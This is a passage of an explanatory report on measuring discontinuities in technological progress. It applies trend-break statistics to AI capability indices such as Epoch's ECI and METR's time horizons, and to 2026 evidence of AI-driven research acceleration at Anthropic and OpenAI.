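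Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent study, has the same difficulty with the fastest journey around the world. The first record by plane, in 1931, was either 11 or 40.5 years ahead of the trend, depending on the model. The first cosmonaut's flight was only one year off one model's prediction, but that model eventually predicts negative journey times.

### Records that did not change the trend

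Some jumps came from unusual decisions about what to build. Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the Great Eastern about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat. It was a financial failure, and no ship exceeded its length for 41 years. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells were small and it could hit only a target the size of a city. Gunmakers may have been able to build something similar much earlier but had no reason to.

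The Great Eastern was an isolated record rather than a level jump, because ship sizes went on growing from their old level until they caught up with it. To tell the two apart, one has to check whether the next few examples stay above the old trend. Where spending is the likely cause, plotting performance against cost instead of time also helps. An AI model that is far better than its predecessors but also cost far more to train may lie exactly on the trend of performance against cost.

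### Jumps that begin faster growth

Other jumps marked the start of a new rate of progress. The researchers noticed a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles an hour a year until 1956 and by 129 miles an hour a year afterwards. Progress in explosives also sped up. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times the power of TNT, which means that power doubled about every year and a half after 1945.

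AI Impacts infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The overlap between jumps and faster growth is partly a product of the method. Suppose growth rises from 1% to 20% a year, with no jump in level. If the next record comes after one year, the method gives a discontinuity of 17 years. If it comes after five years, the result is 87 years. A change in growth rate alone can therefore register as a jump, and the jump looks larger when the data are sparser.

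The method can also miss a change in the rate of progress. After the printing press arrived, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years rather than every 104, but the researchers found no robust jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled car, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising by 164. When the researchers fitted a single line to all the records, they again found no jump of more than ten years' progress. Both changes probably mattered more than the height reached by the Paris Gun's shells.

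### Steps and S-curves in innovation research

Management researchers have studied discontinuities through their effects on companies. In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson compared airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. They identified discontinuities by unusually large percentage improvements in a key measure, such as the capacity of the largest cement kiln. They then distinguished improvements that built on existing firms' skills from those that made these skills obsolete. In their theory, the second kind brings in new companies and drives out old ones. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, the evidence supported their basic hypotheses, although the airline industry had no discontinuity that made existing skills obsolete. This distinction adds information that a discontinuity's size in years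 leaves out, because a huge technical gain can leave an industry's leading firms in place.

In a follow-up study of cement, glass and minicomputers, Anderson and Tushman found that most technical progress came in "eras of ferment", the periods after a discontinuity when rival designs compete before a standard emerges. The first version of the new technology never became the standard design. This fits AI Impacts' figures, in which even the large robust jumps account for only 14% of progress. Much of a breakthrough's value seems to come from later improvements.

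In a 2005 study, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the common view that each technology follows a single S-curve. They found that most progress in 14 technologies across four markets came in irregular steps. Performance stood still for years, rose sharply, then stood still again. They and two colleagues later turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* compares it with eight other models on 25 technologies in six markets. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, its counterpart for disk storage, held for every technology even within a single market.

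Nagy and colleagues, by contrast, found that the general form of Moore's law forecast the costs of 62 technologies fairly well. The results probably differ because this study measured cost, which many small savings can lower a little each year, whereas Sood and Tellis measured performance, which often changes only when someone introduces a better product.

If a technology normally advances in steps, a single step is weak evidence of a break. For example, a technology might gain 40% every four years and nothing in between, an average of 8.8% a year. AI Impacts' formula gives each step a discontinuity of zero if the researcher averages growth over several steps. Estimating the old rate from the flat years alone would give zero growth and make any gain look infinitely large. AI developers also release their models at intervals, so comparing a new model with several earlier releases is safer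 than comparing it with the months since the last one.

### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

Scoring rules can make steady progress look like a jump. In Toby Ord's account of time horizons, a long task is a series of steps with equal chances of failure. The chance of completing a 50-step task is p^50, where p is the accuracy per step. A model completes about 0.5% of these tasks at 90% accuracy per step and about 60% at 99%.

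In the made-up series below, the error rate per step halves every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.63% | 73% |

Applying AI Impacts' formulas to year 2 gives three different results. With a linear trend in completed tasks, year 2 has a 13-year discontinuity, because the gain of 7.2 points is 14 times the gain of the year before. With an exponential trend, year 2 falls half a year behind, because completions grew 15-fold after growing 360-fold the year before. Measured by the error rate per step, year 2 is exactly on trend.

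The 13-year jump is real, because a customer who pays only for finished work would see a useless product become useful within about three years. A forecaster could have predicted it by tracking errors per step, even though the number of finished tasks would have shown almost no progress until year 2. In practice, a model that notices and corrects its own errors will finish more tasks than p^50 implies, and its curve may be less steep.

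### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was central to an argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, described abilities that appear only in larger models and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, for instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but accuracy rose sharply in a version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

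Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only when the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only when the model rates the correct option above the others. Requiring an exact match on a long answer has much the same effect as the 50-step task. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the right one, the sudden rise became a gradual improvement. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

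This explained many of the jumps, but it did not prove that every ability develops smoothly. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The pattern remained when the researchers used gradual scoring rules.

The 2025 paper *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* adds a cause that neither side had emphasised. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, nearly every model either learned the skill or largely failed to. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose smoothly. A developer who trains one model of each size would see a sudden jump at the first size that succeeded, even though the odds of success had been rising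 steadily.

Predicting such gains remains difficult. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) re-examined published results on how test scores change with model size, and found that the scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could completely change the shape of the curve. In 2026, OpenAI reported that new abilities appear at particular levels of pretraining loss. Loss can therefore fall steadily while performance on individual tasks improves suddenly, so a forecast of the loss is not enough to predict when those gains will occur.

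## How can a change of trend be told from noise?

Measurements scatter around their trend, so any series has fast and slow stretches even when its underlying growth rate stays the same. Economists have spent decades developing tests to distinguish such stretches from real breaks, mostly in data on national income and prices. Researchers have recently applied similar methods to AI and found signs that progress sped up in 2024.

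### Testing a date chosen in advance

The simplest test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, needs a suspected date that the researcher picked before looking at the data. The researcher fits one straight line to the whole series, then separate lines to the periods before and after the date. (For exponential growth, the lines go through the logarithms.) In each case, the researcher squares the distance of every reading from its line and adds up the squares. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with what chance would produce:

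F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

Here S₁ is the sum of squares for one line, S₂ the sum for two lines and n the number of readings. The second line adds 2 parameters, which makes 4 in all.

Suppose 20 readings give S₁ = 240 and S₂ = 150. Then F = 45 / 9.375 = 4.8. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.6 only 5% of the time, so by the usual standard this series has a break.

### Searching for the date

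Researchers usually don't know the date of a break in advance. If they test every date and report the one with the largest F-statistic, they are more likely to find a large value by chance. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but still far above 5%.

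In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how much higher the threshold for F should be when the researcher searches for the break date. In a standard case, where two parameters may change and the search covers the middle 70% of a long series, F has to exceed about 5.9 instead of 3.0. The exact figure differs for short series and for series with a time trend. The made-up series with an F of 4.8 therefore passes the test for a break if the researcher knew the date beforehand, but not if the researcher found it by searching.

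The search leaves out both ends of the series because a line through two or three readings can take almost any slope. In a four-year series, this excludes the latest seven months, often the ones people most want to know about. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure can add breaks one at a time, keep each only if it improves the fit by more than chance would, and give a range for each date. It needs a long series because every extra break leaves fewer readings per line.

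### Penalties and predictions

Another approach charges each curve for its complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n·ln(S / n) + p·ln(n)

where S is the sum of squares and p the number of parameters. The curve with the lower BIC wins. In the example, one line has two parameters, while two lines with an unknown date have five. The better fit lowers the BIC by 20 × ln(240 / 150), or 9.4, and the three extra parameters raise it by 3 × ln 20, or 9.0. The two descriptions nearly tie. A similar measure, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), charges 2 per parameter instead of ln(n), so it accepts breaks more readily.

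These methods judge a curve on the same data used to fit it. A stricter check is to hide the later readings, fit each curve to the earlier ones, and see which predicts the hidden readings best. A curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly. But the hidden readings must include enough from after the break, so this check also comes late.

### Random walks that look like breaks

The standard versions of these tests assume that each reading scatters around the line independently, so that an unusually high reading has no effect on the next. In many series, gains last. A random walk with drift follows the rule

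y(t) = y(t − 1) + d + shock

where d, the drift, is the average gain per period. Nothing pulls the series back to its old line after a shock, so one lucky period becomes a permanent lead.

An index that gains 2 points a quarter, plus 3 if a coin lands heads or minus 3 if it lands tails, rises by 8 points a year on average. The rule never changes, but in 31% of years at least three of the four tosses come up heads and the index gains 14 points or more. About one two-year stretch in seven also averages at least 14 points a year. Someone who drew trend lines through such a series would often find a convincing bend.

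A break can also look like a random walk. Many economists had concluded that long American series, such as national output, were random walks. Perron showed in 1989 that the usual tests tend to indicate a random walk even when the series follows a steady trend with a single break. When he allowed for a break in 1929 or 1973, he could reject the random walk for most of the 14 series he examined. Eric Zivot and Andrews objected in 1992 that Perron had already seen the data when he chose these dates. They searched for the dates instead, used a stricter threshold to account for the search, and found weaker evidence against a random walk for many of the series.

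J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond applied the random walk to technology in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using 53 technologies. If the researcher estimates the drift from m years of data and forecasts h years ahead, the typical error is

K·√(h + h²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The h comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast, and the h²/m from having misjudged the drift. With five years of data, the typical error is 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five and 5.5K after ten. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past data and found that errors across many technologies followed this pattern once they allowed for some resemblance between neighbouring shocks. A technology can therefore move a long way from its old line without any change in its underlying rate.

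AI scores probably contain both temporary and lasting noise. A lucky run on a benchmark affects one model's score, while a better training method can be used in every later model.

### How long a real change stays hidden

Suppose the best score on an AI index has been rising by 8 points a year and then starts rising by 15. Single readings scatter by 3 points around the trend. The gap between the old line and the new one is 3.5 points after six months, barely more than the scatter, and 7 points after a year.

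Several readings together give more information than one. The table assumes a reading every three months and a known date for the change. It shows the expected size of the slope change divided by its standard error, the typical error in estimating it. The usual threshold is a ratio of about 2 when the date is known, but searching the data for the date can raise it to about 3.

| Time since the change | Gap above the old trend | Old trend known exactly | Old trend estimated from two years of data | Also estimated, but every shock lasts |
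|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 points | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 12 months | 7 points | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 18 months | 10.5 points | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 24 months | 14 points | 8.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

When the old trend has to be estimated, confirming a near-doubling of the rate takes about 18 months if the date of the break is known and about two years if it is not. In the last column, there is a permanent shock every quarter, typically of 3 points. The ratio then never rises above 1.65, however long the researcher waits, because two years of data from before the break are too few to establish the old drift. A lack of data from before the break can therefore be a bigger obstacle than a lack of data from after it.

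### How researchers build the two main AI measures

No single test covers the whole range of AI models, because a test that is hard enough for the newest ones is impossible for the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this through item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives every model an ability θ and every test a difficulty b, and the chance of success is

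p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply success rises with ability. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores. Two models can then have comparable scores even if they never took the same test, provided other models link the tests. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

METR's time horizon uses a similar curve but replaces the abstract difficulty with human working time. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For each model, it then fits

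ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where t is the human time and α and β are constants for that model. The chance of success is 50% where log₂(t) = α/β. If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes, and the model has a 73% chance on a 32-minute task and a 27% chance on a 128-minute one. The result measures the difficulty of tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is not the time a model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

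A straight line through the logarithms of these horizons, plotted against release dates, gives the doubling time.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a break in April 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a break in ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025, using only the 17 models that set a new record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two lines that had to meet at that date. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after.

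The two lines had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a single line. These figures imply that a single line already explained about 94% of the variation, that the break reduced the sum of squares by about 40%, and that the readings scatter by just under 3 points, much as in the example above. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% ranges were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

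The old slope of 8.3 points a year averages two very different periods. The record rose from 109 points in December 2021 to 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, although scores for the earliest models are very uncertain. It then barely rose for almost a year, reaching only 126.6 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration in April 2024 is therefore the end of this pause.

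April is also five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI suggests as a cause. The requirement that the lines meet can explain the early date. In Epoch AI's newer data, the line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, about 4.7 points above the line for other models, and rises about 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet about seven months earlier, in February, so a fit that requires them to meet can show a jump in September as a bend in the spring.

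### Eight curves and four measures

The April 2026 study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for such a jump. It covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it compared eight curves:

| Curve | Formula for the score y at time t |
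|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Line with an optional bend | one line, or a line with one break if BIC prefers it |
| Line with slight acceleration | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) |

The time horizon is already in logarithms, so a single straight line means ordinary exponential growth, and most of the other curves mean superexponential growth.

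Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, predicted the scores for the following months, then added one more observation and repeated this until the end of the series. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. It also prepared each dataset in four ways, for example with only record-holders or with all the main numbered releases, and checked whether dropping any single observation changed which curve performed best.

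A single line fit the data worse than the alternatives on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best fit came from giving reasoning models a separate trend, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. On any one measure, however, several accelerating curves fit almost as well. The study is therefore good evidence against a constant rate of progress since 2023, but much weaker evidence about whether progress changed abruptly at one date or sped up gradually.

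On WeirdML, the single line did best. Models there get only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that developers have not trained for. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which, by the arithmetic of the example above, is too little to detect even a near-doubling reliably. The result therefore does not rule out a speed-up in WeirdML progress.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Epoch AI separated reasoning models from other models after it was clear that reasoning models had done well, so that curve benefits somewhat from hindsight. Also, all eight candidates describe a smooth path with independent scatter, and none is a random walk with drift. The study therefore does not test whether a few lucky, lasting advances could have produced the same scores without a change in the average rate. Predicting later data gives some protection against mistaking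 such luck for a change of trend, but the periods are short.

### METR's revised doubling times

METR's data show a similar acceleration. In the March 2025 paper that reported the seven-month doubling time, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) noted that the trend may have sped up in 2024. Models released in the following months provided new data to test this.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend:

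| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With either set of tasks, progress since 2024 has been about twice as fast as the average since 2019. Changing the tasks also made the line steeper, because it lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days with the new tasks and 129 to 211 with the old, so the two overlap. The three rows share data, and the later ones contain fewer models, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

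A single new model is weak evidence of a change of trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. Nine months later, when a seven-month doubling time would have predicted 137 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the old tasks. That was more than twice the prediction, but the score's uncertainty range, 109 to 1,225 minutes, included the predicted value. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this range suggests, because all the models attempt the same tasks. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, one of its main authors warns against reading anything into a model scoring 10% or 20% above the previous best (METR, 2026).

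### Do errors in human times explain the speed-up?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are artificial and that its human times come from a small, biased sample. Errors in the human times can create a false acceleration only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles, and the line on the logarithmic scale moves up without changing slope.

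Such an error is possible because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. If a model's horizon rises from 30 minutes to eight hours in 16 months, it has doubled four times, or once every four months. If the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, it has doubled only three times, or once every 5.3 months. To restore a seven-month doubling time, the tasks would have to take just under two and a half hours. Errors in the estimates could easily exaggerate the acceleration, but they would have to be very large to account for all of it.

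In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) checked the trend more systematically by recalculating it with allowances for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and rough estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would be an important bias. Those tasks would then seem too short, and the true trend would be steeper than measured.

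The choice of tasks can also make progress look faster than it is. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems. They found that difficulty rises steadily with the time humans need, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's time horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. The best models crossed most of this range in 2024, going from under 9 minutes in January to 39 in December, so part of that year's leap may come from the choice of tasks.

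This cannot explain the growth in 2025. Between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon on the old tasks rose from 39 to 289 minutes, doubling every four months. Nguyen and Fithian find the normal relation between time and difficulty in that range. It also cannot explain the acceleration in the ECI, which does not use human completion times.

*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the steady exponential comes almost automatically from the logistic formula, since a new model that solves one more task will continue the line. The formula does make gains in ability appear as multiples of time. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, it doesn't use release dates, so it cannot determine how many months pass between doublings.

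### The newest models are the hardest to measure

A horizon estimate is reliable only if the task collection includes tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the model's estimated horizon as 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20. METR later labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

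These errors have little effect on the case for a break in 2024, which depends mainly on models with horizons between a few minutes and a few hours. They do matter for the shape of the curve since then. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth curves to METR's data and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. The newest measurements would normally help distinguish between the curves, but they are the least precise.

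### What is a point on the index worth?

The ECI does not rely on human times, but it has no natural unit. Fixing two models at 130 and 150 sets where the scale starts and how large one point is. The spacing of the other models depends on the assumption that success follows the logistic formula. If the true relation were different, stretching the upper part of the scale could add a bend to the trend or remove one.

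One way to check the ECI scale is to compare it with an outside measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI's latest slopes, from data to September 2026, are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, which imply doublings every 4.3 and 10 months respectively. The faster figure is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, so the two scales agree at least about recent progress.

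That agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the measures are far from independent. The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index cover many of the same models and all use logistic formulas. The ECI and the mathematics index probably also share some tests. Most importantly, all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct solutions. If developers began training heavily on such tasks in 2024, all three measures would speed up together, even if other abilities did not.

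Epoch AI acknowledges that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. But WeirdML complicates an explanation based on ease of checking, because a computer scores its answers too. Its results better fit the idea that models improved fastest under the conditions developers trained them for, where they had many attempts, tools and time to reason.

METR has begun to measure work that is harder to check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical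 arguments. This shows that ability is lower on such tasks. Several more rounds of measurement are needed to establish whether it is also growing more slowly, because a single round cannot show a trend.

### A one-off gain or a lasting change?

The acceleration of 2024 could still turn out to be a one-time jump in level spread over a couple of years, according to a comment under *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. Developers had used little computing power on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they could increase it quickly for a while. Once the two were similar in size, that extra growth would end and the old slope would return. Progress would then be less than a year ahead of the old trend.

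The jump was modest, since the 4.7 points between the two ECI lines in September 2024 equal about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts requires ten years for a discontinuity. The new slope has had a larger effect. Records set by reasoning models stayed close to a straight line of 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. In those 21 months, the steeper slope added about 14 points beyond what the old one would have given, three times the size of the jump. By June 2026, the gain already exceeded the one year allowed in the comment.

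The straight line is also evidence against continuous acceleration over this period, at least among publicly released models. The evidence for a further break in late 2025 comes mainly from Anthropic's internal index. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A return to the old rate would be just as hard to spot as the original break. By the end of August 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5's score, and the trend line had moved about 2.5 points above it. That gap is smaller than the normal scatter of a single reading in the worked example, where a change of this size took 18 months or more to confirm.

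## What explains the faster AI progress reported in 2026?

In November 2026, two sets of internal company data suggested that AI progress had sped up again since the acceleration of 2024. METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. OpenAI published figures showing its pretraining loss falling several times faster from early 2026. METR thinks most of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI systems helping with research, while OpenAI attributes most of its own to long-term investment.

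### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code written and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 people. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

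The main public result is that the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 as their overall judgement. They repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version showed progress about twice as fast, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

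The estimate has risen as newer models have been added. The document Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of those unreleased models finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

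METR estimates that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards.

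Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's report of about 100 pages. According to KSL, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing the causes "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Publishing everything might not settle the question, since METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

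### OpenAI's falling loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. A base model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, which corresponds to 40%. OpenAI's newest models have losses below 0.8, which correspond to probabilities above about 45%.

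The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In METR's fitted trend, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate and less than eleven months at the new one. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

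The range is wide partly because the old rate averages two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 by this measure, and that steady improvement started with GPT-5.3. A trend line that starts after GPT-4 therefore gives a lower old rate and a larger speed-up.

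METR notes that standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. These laws have the form

loss = E + k·C^(−α)

where C is training compute, k and α are constants, and E is the floor, the part of the text that no model could predict. If compute grows by a constant percentage each year, the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage too, so the yearly gains get smaller. With a floor of 0.5 and a 10% yearly reduction, for example, a loss of 0.90 would fall by 0.04 in the first year and 0.036 in the second. A sevenfold speed-up needs a large change in algorithms, data or the growth of compute.

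In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "in a smaller part to automation". It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Pachocki's case for watching this number rests largely on mathematics. OpenAI had tested its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to get one groundbreaking result after another. Mowshowitz replies that this does not show that the lower loss caused them, because almost everything about the models was improving at once. The evidence also comes from only one company crossing one threshold. But if the ability to do AI research appears in the same way, AI's contribution could go from small to large within one generation of models, and a forecaster who extrapolated from its past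 contribution would miss the change.

### Why the measures disagree

The two accelerations are in different measures, and neither shows up clearly everywhere it might be expected to:

| Measure | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| AECI of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | about 7 times as fast since February 2026 |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | apparently faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's |
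| Epoch Capabilities Index | no break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster |
| METR Capability Index, METR's own combined score | no break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published figures on 4 December 2026 that show how far loss and ability can come apart. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
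|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the AECI. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which barely changes that loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet followed the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

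Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposal that companies agree to limits based on pretraining loss. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. Pachocki had already conceded that pretraining loss leaves out reasoning, so the two companies agree on that omission but disagree about how much it matters.

In 2026, by contrast, loss fell quickly while the capability indices stayed on trend. This is odd given Kaplan's table, in which GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, but Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models is 14 points a year.

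In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich point out that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that both capability indices let them write at length. They suggest that OpenAI's progress could have come mainly from improvements in this skill in 2024 and 2025 and mainly from better base models in 2026. Total capability would then keep rising at a steady rate while each part sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI had already found that developers used more compute per answer, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning, all within the same few months of 2024.

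METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a kind of note that gets less review than its reports. It requires something of a coincidence, because the gains from base models would have to grow about as fast as the other gains shrank. It's also possible that a 0.028 reduction in loss added 10 points at GPT-4.5's level but would add much less now. OpenAI, however, expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the loss floor.

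OpenAI's loss therefore cannot confirm METR's finding about Anthropic. The timing differs by about four months, and the clearest acceleration at each company is in a different measure.

### Did AI speed up the research?

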